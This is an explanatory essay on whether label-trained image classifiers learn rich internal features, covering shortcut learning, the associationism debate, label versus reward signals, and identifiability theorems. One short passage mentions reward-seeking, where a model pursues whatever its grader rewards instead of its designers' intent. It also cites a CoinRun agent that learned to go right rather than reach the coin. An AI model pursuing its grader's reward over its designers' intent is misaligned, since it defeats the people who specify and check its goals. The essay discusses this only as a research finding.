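# Do image classifiers trained on labels learn rich internal representations?

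## The dispute and the terms needed to follow it

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns pictures to a fixed list of categories, or classes, such as cow, horse, freight car and hummingbird. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple calculations whose numerical settings come from examples rather than from a programmer. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* (2025) explains that it is hard to see how a programmer would even begin to specify what countless cats have in common across different backgrounds and camera angles. Developers therefore collect photographs, people attach a class name, called a label, to each one, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network until its answers mostly match the labels.

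Image classifiers learn from labels that carry little information. The label "cow" on a photograph doesn't describe the animal's horns, legs or hide, or the meadow in the background. Networks trained on such labels can still sort new photographs very accurately, but researchers disagree about what forms inside the networks during training. The networks might learn narrow links between surface details and labels, a general description of how things look, or something in between. The answer matters to anyone who wants to use a classifier on pictures unlike its training pictures, or to reuse its internal representations for another task. It also bears on a much older argument about how far learning by association can go.

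### How a classifier works and how it learns

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of pixels, with three numbers for each pixel giving its amounts of red, green and blue. A picture 224 pixels on a side therefore contains 150,528 numbers. The network's first layer contains many units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing any negative value with zero. The outputs of the first layer are the inputs of the second, and so on, often through dozens of layers.

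A layer's representation of an image is the pattern of activity that the image produces in that layer. A feature is a property of the image that either a single unit or a weighted combination of units (a direction in the layer's activity) responds to. The last layer, called the readout, turns the final representation into one score per class. Each score is a weighted sum of the activities in that representation.

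A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Suppose a network with three classes scores a photograph 2 for cow, 1 for horse and 0 for sheep. The powers are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Training needs a measure of how bad an answer is, called a loss. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. In this example, the loss is 0.41 if the photograph shows a cow and 2.41 if it shows a sheep. A method called gradient descent then works out, for every weight in the network, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. An algorithm called backpropagation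 computes all these slopes in one backward pass from the readout towards the pixels, so a mistake changes the first layer as well as the last. Training repeats this over the whole collection of photographs, usually many times.

Training on labels sets a target only for the network's final answer, and both the hopes and the doubts about it start from that fact. The weights in the middle layers change in whatever way lowers the loss on that answer, and a person looking at a middle layer might or might not find anything there that has a name.

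### Three views of what labels produce

On one view, the network learns associations between cues and labels. A cue is any property that helps to predict the label, such as shape, texture or background. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that training a network to tell classes apart favours any feature that separates them in the training data, whether or not it is part of what people mean by the class. If most photographed cows stand on grass, a network can often get the label "cow" right by detecting grass. Geirhos and colleagues call this kind of rule a shortcut. It works on the training pictures and on test pictures from the same source, but fails when conditions change. They do not expect larger collections to solve the problem, because many shortcuts rest on real regularities (cows do mostly graze on grass) that large collections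 also contain. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) reports more recent cases, in which a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, links graffiti to the class "freight car" and bird feeders to "hummingbird".

Other researchers think that general features are the best way to get labels right, so a network that gets enough labels right will tend to have such features. Zhou and Klindt (2026) give this idea a mathematical form in *Complete or Sparse*. They assume that latent variables, which are underlying factors such as shape, size and lighting, produce each image, and that the log-odds between any two labels are a weighted sum of these variables. They prove that if the representation has enough dimensions, every network with the lowest possible cross-entropy loss encodes the variables that matter for the labels as weighted mixtures, even though it could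 in principle have scrambled them. The result applies only to perfect training under these assumptions, and it doesn't show that networks encode variables that make no difference to the labels.

A third group accepts that classifiers learn useful features but worries that these features are poorly organized. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) distinguish an adequate representation, which solves the task, from an ideal one. They conjecture that conventional training tends to split a single concept into disconnected pieces and to tie together things that should be independent. They illustrate this with an image generator in which the units that change a person's hair colour also change the foliage in the background. Their experiments use small networks that each draw one picture, so the conjecture remains a hypothesis for classifiers.

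A classifier can also learn good features without using them, because the readout may give some directions in the representation zero weight. This is possible in Zhou and Klindt's theorem, where the best representation has the form Az + ν. Here z stands for the latent variables, Az is the mixture that reaches the class scores, and ν (the Greek letter nu) is a remainder that the readout cancels out. The loss does not depend on ν, so ν could be noise or a good description of the animal's outline that plays no part in the answer.

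### The argument over association

The first view has a long history in associationism, a family of theories that explain thought by a creature's history of experience. In the basic form, which goes back to David Hume, the more often a creature has met X together with Y, the more readily the thought of X later brings on the thought of Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* separates four claims that people often hold together, about how creatures learn, how thoughts follow each other, the structure of what the mind stores, and the underlying machinery. A person can accept any of these and reject the rest, which matters for neural networks.

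Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, criticized neural networks for their likeness to associationism. Connectionism was then the usual name for work on neural networks as models of the mind, and in their view it treats learning as "basically a sort of statistical modeling". The weights come to reflect how often things occurred together in training, and the network produces the output most strongly associated with a given input. They granted that hidden units, the ones between input and output, could detect more abstract patterns than older associationist devices could, but they thought networks lacked representations with parts. A person who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, because the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement. A network may have a unit for the first thought and none for the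 second. They made the same point about perception, arguing that an animal that can learn that a triangle is above a square can also learn that the square is above the triangle.

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had already tried many times to put structured representations into networks. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, continued the argument by retesting a method that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had developed to make networks combine invented words systematically. The network struggled with rules only slightly outside its training range, and it was unsystematic on many problems inside that range. They also offer a thought experiment that applies to classifiers, about a language with exactly four sentences, which a logician would write aRa, aRb,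 bRa and bRb. A system that stored these sentences as a plain list would handle all four correctly, but the list wouldn't explain why they belong together, so a system can behave correctly without any structure behind its behaviour.

In *The New Associationism*, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2026) accepts much of the 1988 description but resists its conclusion. Gradient descent is gradual, is driven by errors, and works in much the same way for pictures, language and games, as associationists always thought learning did. But Rothschild separates the slow process that sets the weights from the fast process that runs when the trained network receives a new input. He writes, "What associationist training produces, however, is not itself associationist." His main example is the large language model. Small error corrections over vast amounts of text produce a system that works through unfamiliar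 problems in a way that looks much more like reasoning than like conditioning.

This seems right as a point of logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly argues that, in principle, associative learning in people need not produce only associations. A child whose father always cooks as soon as he gets home may merely associate him with dinner, or may come to believe that if their father is home, dinner will come soon. So even if training merely correlates images with labels, it doesn't follow that the network contains merely correlations between surface cues and labels.

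That step is harder to fill in, and for classifiers Rothschild gives less help than his slogan suggests. His evidence about trained systems comes mostly from language models. He treats the image classifier as the case closest to the old theory, writing that a network learning to classify corresponds closely to classical conditioning, the process by which Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a bell. He offers some evidence that successive layers in vision networks encode edges and textures, then parts of objects. But he doesn't think error correction always uncovers the structure behind the data, and he notes that deep networks trained on extensive observations of physical systems do not recover Newton's laws.

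He also attributes much of deep learning's success to architecture, the wiring that designers fix before training begins. In a convolutional network, for example, the same weights apply to every small area of the image. If a convolutional classifier has rich features, the labels may not be the only reason. Geirhos and colleagues give a small example in which a network without that constraint told stars from moons by their position in the picture, a rule that convolutional wiring would have prevented it from using.

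The logic leaves open which of two properties a learner picks up when they always occur together, a problem associationists know well. Kamin's 1969 experiments, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, show how much can depend on which cue is learned first. Rats that had learned that a light predicts a shock learned nothing about a sound that later accompanied the light. The usual explanation is that learning requires a prediction error, and the light had already removed it. Something similar could happen in a classifier. Once grass predicts the label "cow" nearly every time, the loss is small and little remains to push the weights towards the animal. Or the network could learn the animal's outline first and then learn little about grass. Rothschild's distinction doesn't settle which happens, and finding out would take an experiment on an actual network.

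Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn by acting and receiving rewards), has a more basic complaint. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 podcast interview about the limits of language models, he told the host, Dwarkesh Patel, that "Supervised learning is not something that happens in nature." Supervised learning means training on inputs paired with correct outputs, and label training is the textbook example. Sutton argued that animals such as squirrels never get examples of desired behaviour, and that they learn about the world by seeing that one event follows another and by trying things and experiencing the consequences.

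Rothschild concedes that nature does not supply animals with labelled training sets, but he answers that animals may construct supervised problems out of their own experience. One tradition in neuroscience holds that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, in which case the next input is the correct answer to the last prediction. Dopamine signals in mammals also seem to track the gap between expected and actual reward. He calls this evidence suggestive, and it is a reasonable defence of error correction. It is a weaker defence of training on fixed human labels, because the next moment of experience contains far more detail than the word "cow". Predicting sensory input resembles self-supervised learning, in which the training targets come from the data themselves. Even if Sutton is right about how animals learn, a training method that does not occur in nature can still produce good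 features.

### Five things "rich" can mean

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "rich", which covers at least five properties. Each has its own kind of test.

1. The information can be decoded. An experimenter freezes the network, collects its representations and trains a simple new classifier on them, usually a linear probe, to read off some property such as whether the animal has horns.
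2. The network uses the information in its decision. Here the experimenter changes the property in the image, or the activity that carries it, and checks whether the class scores move.
3. The decision survives changed conditions. Test pictures from the same source as the training pictures cannot separate a rule about cows from a rule about grass, since both rules give the same answers there. Pictures that differ systematically can.
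4. The features serve new tasks. The experimenter keeps the representation and trains a fresh readout for a different job, which researchers call transfer.
5. The representation has an orderly layout, so that one factor can vary without disturbing the others. If the background changes and the animal does not, the part of the activity that stands for the animal should stay as it was.

Photographs of cows show how the results of these tests can differ. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows an image-recognition system's output for three such photographs. According to the scores reprinted in *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022), the system gave "cow", "pasture" and "grass" 0.99 each for a cow in an Alpine pasture. (The scores add up to more than one, so the system must rate each tag separately instead of using softmax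 to divide probability among them.) For a cow on a beach, the five highest tags were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", none of them an animal. For a third photograph, also by the sea, the system gave "mammal" 0.96, but "cow" was still missing from the top five. The system fails the third test on these pictures, though the "mammal" score suggests that it still extracted some information about the animal.

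Suppose a cow detector's final representation consists of two numbers: g, which is 1 when the picture contains grass and 0 otherwise, and s, which is 1 when it contains the outline of a cow and 0 otherwise. The readout computes a cow score of 3g + s − 2 and gives "no cow" a fixed score of 0. A cow on grass scores 2, which softmax turns into a probability of 0.88. A cow on sand scores −1 (probability 0.27), so the detector misses it. An empty meadow scores 1 (probability 0.73), so the detector reports a cow. But s is correct in every picture, so a probe could read it perfectly, and a new readout with a large weight on s would detect cows on sand. The outline also has some influence on the original readout's decision, since adding a cow to the meadow raises the probability from 0.73 to 0.88.

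A second detector keeps the same two numbers but uses the readout 3g − 2. A probe can still find the outline, but the outline no longer affects the score. A third detector replaces the two numbers with one that is active only for cows on grass and another that is active only for cows elsewhere. Its cow score is −2, plus 4 if either number is active, so it recognises every cow with a probability of 0.88. It can still fail when its features are reused. If a farmer trains a new readout on them to open a gate for cows, using only pictures taken on grass, the second number is zero in every picture. Training therefore never changes that number's weight from its starting value of zero, and the gate stays shut for a cow on sand.

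| Test | Score 3g + s − 2 | Score 3g − 2 | Separate numbers for cows on grass and elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe can decode the outline | yes | yes | yes |
| The outline affects the decision | yes, weakly | no | yes |
| The decision survives a change of background | no | no | yes |
| The features serve the gate task | yes | yes | only on grass |
| Outline and background vary independently | yes | yes | no |

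Both sides could describe the first detector correctly, one by citing its failure on sand as evidence that labels teach only associations, and the other by citing the faultless s inside it as evidence that labels teach general features. The first two detectors also give matching yes-or-no answers for every picture, so counting correct answers would never tell them apart.

In real photographs, a cow on a beach may differ from a cow in a meadow in more than its background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) examines CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text, and finds that background causes only a small fraction of CLIP's errors on a test meant to expose reliance on background. Failures on flamingos, for instance, may come from the birds' poses. To show that the background caused an error, an experimenter has to change the background and keep the animal the same.

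## How reward and penalty differ from a label as a training signal

A label gives the correct class even when the network has chosen another one. An animal trainer usually cannot tell the animal the correct choice. When a pigeon pecks at one of several pictures, it either gets food or doesn't, and nothing shows it which picture it should have pecked. A programmer can train an image classifier under the same restriction by having a program return 1 when the network picks the correct class and 0, or perhaps −1, when it picks a wrong one.

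Sutton's objection to supervised learning suggests that learning from reward and penalty is more natural than learning from labels. A reward or penalty also supplies much less information than a label. If labels teach only narrow associations, it matters whether labels in particular cause this or whether any feedback on the final answer would have the same effect.

### The update to the class scores

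Call the network's score for class k z_k, and call its probability for that class π_k. Softmax sets π_k to e^(z_k) divided by S, the sum of these powers over all classes. If the correct class is y, the cross-entropy loss is −log π_y, which equals log S − z_y. When z_k rises slightly, log S rises at the rate π_k, and the term −z_y changes only if k is the correct class. The slope of the loss is therefore π_k for each wrong class and π_y − 1 for the correct one. Gradient descent moves the scores the opposite way, in proportion to

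e_y − π

where π is the list of predicted probabilities and e_y is a list with 1 in the correct class's place and 0 everywhere else.

Now suppose that the network chooses a class at random according to its probabilities, and that a correct choice earns a reward of 1. The average, or expected, reward is then simply π_y. The slope of log π_y is e_y − π, and the slope of a logarithm is the slope of the original quantity divided by that quantity. Training that climbs towards a higher expected reward therefore moves the scores in proportion to

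π_y(e_y − π)

Suppose a network gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for a picture, and the third class is correct. Training on the label changes the scores in proportion to (−0.7, −0.2, 0.9), and training on expected reward changes them in proportion to (−0.07, −0.02, 0.09). Both updates have the same direction, but the second is ten times smaller because the correct class has a probability of only 0.1.

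Backpropagation computes the changes to earlier layers from these score changes, using only the picture and the current weights. For a single picture, expected reward therefore moves every weight in the same direction as the label would. If one step of label training strengthens a detector for horns, one step of expected-reward training on that picture also strengthens it, but by a smaller amount.

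On average, adding a penalty for wrong answers has the same effect as taking larger steps. With 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, the expected reward is π_y − (1 − π_y), or 2π_y − 1. Its slope is twice that of π_y, so the update doubles to (−0.14, −0.04, 0.18). A penalty of −5 would multiply the original update by six.

### Which pictures count most

The factor π_y matters more once training involves many pictures, because it differs from one picture to the next.

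| Probability of the correct class | Push on its score from a label | Push from expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

When a network is trained on labels, the pictures it gets most badly wrong have the largest effect on training. Those pictures have almost no effect when the network is trained to maximize expected reward, where the largest effect comes from pictures it has an even chance of classifying correctly.

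This difference could affect how much a network relies on shortcuts. The cow detector with the score 3g + s − 2 gives a cow on grass a probability of 0.88 and a cow on sand 0.27. Training on labels would push the cow score up by 0.12 for the first picture and 0.73 for the second, so the cow on sand counts about six times as much. Training on expected reward would push it up by about 0.1 and 0.2, so the cow on sand counts only about twice as much. Reward might therefore leave a network more dependent on grass than labels would, but this calculation covers only a single step, and none of the experiments below tests it.

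### One guess at a time

Expected reward is an average over every guess the network might make. In practice the program usually sees one guess, or a few, and gets a verdict on each. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits, since a gambler learns only what the chosen machine pays. The standard method, policy gradient, changes the scores in proportion to R(e_A − π), where A is the guessed class and R is the reward. In the three-class example it gives these updates:

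| Guess | Chance | Update if a wrong answer earns 0 | Update if a wrong answer earns −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First class (wrong) | 0.7 | (0, 0, 0) | (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) |
| Second class (wrong) | 0.2 | (0, 0, 0) | (0.7, −0.8, 0.1) |
| Third class (correct) | 0.1 | (−0.7, −0.2, 0.9) | (−0.7, −0.2, 0.9) |
| Average | | (−0.07, −0.02, 0.09) | (−0.14, −0.04, 0.18) |

A correct guess produces the same update as the label would, but a wrong guess produces either no update or an imprecise one. After a penalty for guessing the first class, the score of the second class rises twice as much as the third's, even though the second class is also wrong. These errors cancel out over many guesses, but a network that rarely guesses correctly needs a great many of them.

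One bit is enough information to choose between two equally likely options. With 1,000 equally common classes, a label carries log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. A reward or penalty indicates only whether the network's guess was correct. If the network guesses uniformly at random, it is correct on average once in 1,000 tries, and the feedback carries an average of −0.001 log₂ 0.001 − 0.999 log₂ 0.999, or about 0.011 bits. This is nearly 900 times less than the label carries, because the feedback reveals the label only when the guess is correct and otherwise rules out just one of the 1,000 classes.

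The gap in information between a label and a reward or penalty narrows as the network improves. When a guess has a 50% chance of being right, the reward or penalty carries one bit. When there are only two classes, it also reveals the label, because a penalty for guessing "odd" means the answer is "even".

### Reward as part of an update rule

In the formula R(e_A − π), R is only a number that multiplies an update, although the words "reward" and "penalty" suggest something a pupil wants or fears. *Models Don't "Get Reward"* makes the same argument about reinforcement learning in general. The network acts, a separate program scores the actions, and gradient descent changes the weights so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The score is never an input to the network. The essay compares this to breeding from the dogs that happen to sit on command, without giving them biscuits.

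A classifier takes in pixels, and the label "cow" affects it only by changing its weights, which is also how a reward affects a network. So there is no reason to expect richer features from reward just because a reward sounds desirable.

The breeding comparison is slightly inaccurate because gradient descent computes a useful direction in which to adjust every weight, whereas a breeder waits for lucky variants. Some systems also have an extra output that learns to predict the reward, and the reward serves as a label for that output. OpenAI has studied a further complication it calls reward-seeking, in which a model learns to pursue whatever its grader rewards instead of what its designers intended. A model would need some representation of the grading process to do this, and a network that turns pictures of digits into ten scores has little opportunity to form one.

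### Can so few bits train rich features?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, has long argued that the amount of information in the training signal limits what a network can learn. The AI news site Synced (2019) reported his view that the number of examples needed to train a large system depends on how much information the system has to predict. On this view, labels and rewards are both too narrow to produce machines with human-level intelligence. In colloquium slides, LeCun (2022) compared learning to a cake, in which self-supervised learning is the cake itself, labels are the icing, and reward is the cherry. He estimated that labels provide 10 to 10,000 bits per sample, while reward provides "a few bits for some samples".

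ImageNet's usual training set has about 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 classes, so all its labels together hold less than 13 million bits, or about 1.6 megabytes. If a network instead made one random guess per picture and was told only whether each guess was right, that feedback would supply less than 15,000 bits, or under two kilobytes. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, has about 25 million weights, so even the labels hold too little information to specify each weight individually.

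Neither a label nor a reward or penalty has to specify the weights, because most of the detail in an update comes from the picture. Backpropagation changes each weight in proportion to the product of two numbers, the gradient at the unit the weight feeds into and the activity arriving through that weight. If a first-layer unit takes input from the whole picture, a single training step adds a faint copy of the picture to its weights or subtracts one from them, and the feedback affects only the sign and strength of that copy. Over many pictures, whatever the useful ones share builds up and the rest tends to cancel, so the feedback selects among structures already present in the images.

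This answers part of LeCun's argument. A feature can contain far more detail than the feedback that selected it. But selection still needs information, and one bit of feedback can at best halve the number of possibilities. If every cow in the training set stands on grass, neither a million rewards nor a million labels can separate the outline from the grass. LeCun's argument, at least as Synced reports it, is also about how many examples training needs, and experiments support that claim fairly well.

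### Classifiers trained with right/wrong feedback

The simplest experiments use MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. In *Delightful Policy Gradient*, Osband (2026) trained a network with 100 hidden units to guess the digit, with feedback only on whether each guess was correct. Plain policy gradient learned more slowly than cross-entropy training on the same network. Drawing more guesses per image reduced the noise from guessing and lowered the error, but only to the level that the exact expected-reward update reaches. Noise therefore explains part of reward's disadvantage, and the rest comes from the factor π_y, which gives more weight to images the network already classifies well.

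Osband's method multiplies each update by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor is close to 1 when an unlikely guess turns out to be correct and close to 0 when an unlikely guess turns out to be wrong. In the simplest version, this changes an image's average weight from π_y, the probability the model gives the correct label, to π_y/(1 + π_y). An image with a π_y of 0.9 gets about five times the weight of an image at 0.1, instead of nine times. Cross-entropy weights both equally. The change closed roughly half the gap to cross-entropy on MNIST, with no extra feedback.

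Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, repeated the task with one guess per image and 10,000 training steps. Plain policy gradient finished with an error of 5.3 per cent. GRPO, a common method for training language models that rescales rewards by their spread, finished at 5.9 per cent. Kaddour's method turns each verdict into target probabilities, lowering the probability of the guessed class if the guess was wrong, and trains the network towards those targets. Its error was 2.9 per cent. When Kaddour kept the same standardized rewards but replaced the targets with an ordinary policy-gradient update, the error rose to 7.2 per cent. The choice of update rule therefore matters a good deal, even when the feedback is equally sparse.

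ImageNet is much harder, because an untrained network guesses correctly about once in 1,000 tries. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Tajwar and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50 on it from scratch for 20 passes through the data, with a reward of 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. The network showed no sign of learning with plain policy gradient, even with many guesses per image. After 1,500 steps, its probability for the correct class on 1,000 test images was still below 0.003. They attribute this to the tiny updates that a starting probability of 0.001 produces, and note that a network with some earlier training might do better.

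Their remedy is to add up the updates from the successful guesses and divide by the number of successes, whereas plain policy gradient divides by the number of guesses. In a classifier, every correct guess gives the same update as the label, e_y − π. So apart from a correction that reduces noise, an image with at least one success gets the update that cross-entropy would give it, and an image with none gets no update. If each guess has a 0.001 probability of being correct, about 64 per cent of images have at least one success in 1,024 guesses. With about that many guesses or more, the results came close to those of cross-entropy training. GRPO also improved with more guesses but remained behind.

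Reward succeeds in this experiment only in the sense that right/wrong feedback can replace labels after a long search. With enough guesses, the network picks the correct class by chance, and feedback that the guess is right reveals the label.

These three papers measure accuracy and the size and direction of updates. They don't test what the networks' representations contain, which can't be determined from accuracy alone.

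### What reward-trained representations contain

In *Unsupervisedly Learned Representations*, Nissani (2020) looked briefly inside a digit classifier trained by reward. The network had 300 hidden units. The reward was 1 for each correct answer and 10 for five in a row, and the penalty was 5 for each mistake. The network's test error was 1.98 per cent, practically equal to the 2.09 per cent of a label-trained network of the same size. But reward training took 880 passes through the data to bring the training error down to 0.4 per cent, compared with 42 for label training.

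Nissani then trained a similar network on a simpler task, picking odd digits and passing on even ones, and it reached about 99 per cent accuracy. He froze the 300 hidden units and trained a linear probe on them to identify all ten digits, and the probe got about 72 per cent right. He concluded that the representation separated odd from even and apparently held "not much more".

That seems too harsh. If the hidden units had encoded only whether a digit was odd or even, they would have allowed only 20 per cent accuracy on ten equally common digits, since five digits would remain possible each time. They evidently kept a lot of information about individual digits. But a linear classifier working directly on MNIST pixels usually gets about 92 per cent right, so the odd/even network had also made some distinctions harder to read than they were in the raw image.

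It is doubtful whether reward caused the loss. The task has only two answers, so each reward or penalty reveals the correct label, and Nissani reports no label-trained odd/even network for comparison. The narrow task may be responsible, and other researchers have examined this possibility by training networks with labels for only eight broad classes. Nissani's network also had an extra output that learned to predict future reward from the same hidden units, so prediction as well as trial and error shaped its representation.

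Nissani wanted to show that animals could learn good representations from reward without any labels. A real cat that mistakes a dog for a mouse gets bitten without anyone having to label the dog. In a simulation, the program needs the photograph's label to decide whether to give the penalty, even though the learner never sees that label. All the reward-trained classifiers above depend on labels in this way, and so do experiments that use food to train animals to sort pictures.

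*Divergent representations of ethological visual inputs* (Lindsay, Merel and colleagues, 2021) made a much fuller comparison, using eight convolutional networks with the same architecture. All were trained on the same kind of pictures, the view through the eyes of a simulated rodent. One network was part of a system that earned reward for moving the rodent's body in four tasks, such as leaping over gaps and searching a maze. Four learned from labels to predict the reward that followed a picture, the task in progress, the rodent's orientation, or all three. The other three learned without labels, two by reconstructing the picture and one by judging whether two pictures were consecutive.

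The researchers compared the networks with representational similarity analysis, which checks whether two systems treat the same pairs of pictures as similar. The reward-trained network differed most from the others. Its units were also more selective, each responding to fewer pictures. The researchers estimated how many independent directions a representation used by counting those needed to account for 85 per cent of the variation in the last layer's activity.

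| Training of the network | Outputs | Directions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Labels: predict the reward | 1 | 1.33 |
| Labels: name the task | 4 | 4.33 |
| Labels: predict orientation | 3 | 3.67 |
| Labels: all three | 8 | 7 |
| No labels: judge whether pictures are consecutive | 1 | 5.33 |
| No labels: reconstruct the picture (two networks) | 12,288 | 8 and 10.67 |
| Reward: move the rodent | 38 | 22 |

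The first and last rows matter most for LeCun's argument. Both involve a single reward number as the signal. The last layer kept little more than one direction of variation when the network had to predict that number, but 22 when the number guided a system with a body to control. So the size of the feedback signal does not by itself determine how varied the representation becomes, and the task the network must use the picture for seems to matter more.

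The 38 movement outputs do not fully explain the difference. Lindsay and colleagues trained networks to predict the rodent's next movements, but networks given only visual input did poorly. When they added the body's position as an input, the network learned not to use the images at all. They suggest that the reward-trained system used vision to recognize goals and plan over longer periods.

This does not show that reward is better than labels for classification, because the reward-trained network earned reward for movement and never had to name a class. There was also only one reward-trained network, compared with three copies of each of the others. Untrained networks also had a high number of directions in the last layer, so a high count can mean that training has not yet compressed anything. Probes for the task, the reward and the orientation are a better measure of useful content. The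 reward-trained network did well on the task probe and fairly well on the other two, but several networks did well on the task probe, including untrained ones. The reward-trained network's second recorded layer was also the best average match to activity in mouse visual cortex.

The untrained networks offer some support for the idea that the training signal only selects among representations a network already has. In the earlier layers, their representations were fairly similar to those of the trained networks, so much of what a network represents is available before any feedback. Lindsay and colleagues conclude that the architecture alone has a large influence. Many of the trained networks were less similar to the untrained ones by the last layer, where the training objective had more effect.

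If the images supply the structure, their variety should matter too. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a reward-trained network that plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and traps to reach a coin. They identified features that a person could interpret, edited the network using that analysis, and confirmed the effects by checking which hazards now made the character fail. Their results depended on a program that generates new levels for the game, so they proposed that interpretable features appear when the training scenes are diverse enough. They found supporting evidence in the relationship between interpretability and generalization, the ability to cope with new levels.

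Varying the scenery doesn't help if the crucial cue stays the same. *Models Don't "Get Reward"* describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. Going to the coin and going right both earned the reward every time, so the reward favoured them equally. When the researchers moved the coin to the left, the trained agent still went right. OpenAI mentions this case alongside a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognize which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of the signs of disease.

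## What theory says labels can make a network learn

The CoinRun agent and the pneumonia classifier both learned a rule that worked in training and failed afterwards. Mathematical theory can help show whether training on labels tends to produce such rules, but the results at first seem to conflict. Some theorems show that a network with the lowest possible loss recovers the factors that produced the images. Other results predict that training favours the easiest cue and erases differences between images of the same class.

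### When the lowest loss recovers the latent variables

*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) assumes a simplified model of how pictures are generated. Each picture has d latent variables, which together place it at a point on a sphere. The pictures in each class scatter around a centre on the sphere. A fixed process turns each point into pixels, and no two points produce the same picture. The network is given only the pixels and the class labels. The paper proves that if the network reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy loss, the activity of each unit in its final representation is a weighted sum of the latent variables, so a linear probe can recover them.

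Labels can carry this much information because the classes overlap. A picture halfway between cow and horse gets each label half the time, and a picture slightly closer to cow gets "cow" slightly more often. To reach the lowest loss, the network has to match these probabilities for every picture, so its scores must depend on where the picture lies between the two classes. Each pair of classes fixes the position along one line, and enough pairs fix it completely if the class centres spread out in all d dimensions, which takes at least d + 1 classes.

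Reizinger and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data by measuring how much of the variation in the true latent variables a linear function of the representation could explain.

| Latent variables | Classes | Scatter within each class | Variation recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | moderate | 97.5% |
| 5 | 100 | moderate | 99.8% |
| 5 | 100 | very small | 65.5% |
| 10 | 100 | moderate | 97.2% |
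| 20 | 100 | moderate | 82.1% |

Recovery was worst when the classes were very tight. This is likely because tight classes overlap less, so most labels are nearly certain and the network has fewer graded probabilities to match.

They also trained networks on images of simple objects, using only the object's category as the label. On the Shapes 3D images, a linear probe on the network's representation predicted the object's size with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.21 for a probe on the pixels. For an object's horizontal position in photographs of a robot arm, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.14.

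These results are encouraging, but the theorem doesn't predict them. An object's category does not depend on its size or position, so predicting the labels did not require the network to encode either. The architecture may have preserved this information, and a comparison with raw pixels cannot rule that out. For ImageNet photographs, Reizinger and colleagues did compare trained networks with untrained ones. Linear probes on two trained classifiers detected most of the properties that human annotators had marked, such as shape and texture, at better than chance. Probes could also detect a few properties, such as brightness, from untrained networks or from the pixels.

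### How many directions the labels fix

Zhou and Klindt's theorem separates what the labels determine from what they leave open. It states that every network with the lowest possible loss satisfies

h(z) = Az + ν(z), with UA = W*

Here z is the list of latent variables, h(z) is the final representation of the picture, and ν is the remainder that the readout cancels, which can be any function of z. W* is a table of the true weights, with a row for each class and a column for each latent variable. Softmax turns the scores W*z into the true label probabilities. U is the network's readout, and A specifies how strongly each latent variable feeds into each activity. The equation UA = W* means that the readout turns Az into the true scores.

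The proof starts from the average cross-entropy loss, which is the unavoidable uncertainty in the labels plus a penalty for any mismatch between the predicted and true probabilities. A network with enough units can bring the penalty to zero, so any network that minimizes the loss must predict the true probabilities. Under softmax, the logarithm of the ratio between two class probabilities is the difference between their scores. The network's score differences must therefore equal the true log ratios, which are weighted sums of the latent variables. So the part of the representation that affects these differences must also consist of weighted sums of those variables.

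The number of classes limits how much of a representation the labels can fix. Adding the same amount to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between scores matter, and C classes have only C − 1 independent differences. At most C − 1 independent mixtures of latent variables can therefore reach the readout. Labels with two classes fix a single direction. ImageNet's 1,000 classes fix at most 999, while the final representation of ResNet-50 has 2,048 dimensions, so the labels leave at least 1,049 dimensions unconstrained.

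Suppose that pictures of cows and horses vary in shape, s, and colour, c, and that the log-odds of "cow" are 4s. The rows of W* are then (2, 0) for cow and (−2, 0) for horse. Three networks could represent a picture by the pairs of activities (2s, 0), (2s, c) and (2s, c²), and each could use the first activity as the cow score and its negative as the horse score. All three would give a picture with s = 1 a cow probability of 0.98, whatever its colour. They would have the same loss, even though a linear probe could read the colour perfectly from (2s, c) and not at all from (2s, 0).

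A variable that affects the label may still not be separately readable from the network. If the log-odds are 3s + c, where s is shape and c is colour, the best network has to encode that sum but need not encode s and c individually. A picture with s = 1 and c = 0 gets the same score as one with s = 0 and c = 3. Adding a third class that depended on a different mixture of shape and colour would make s and c separately readable.

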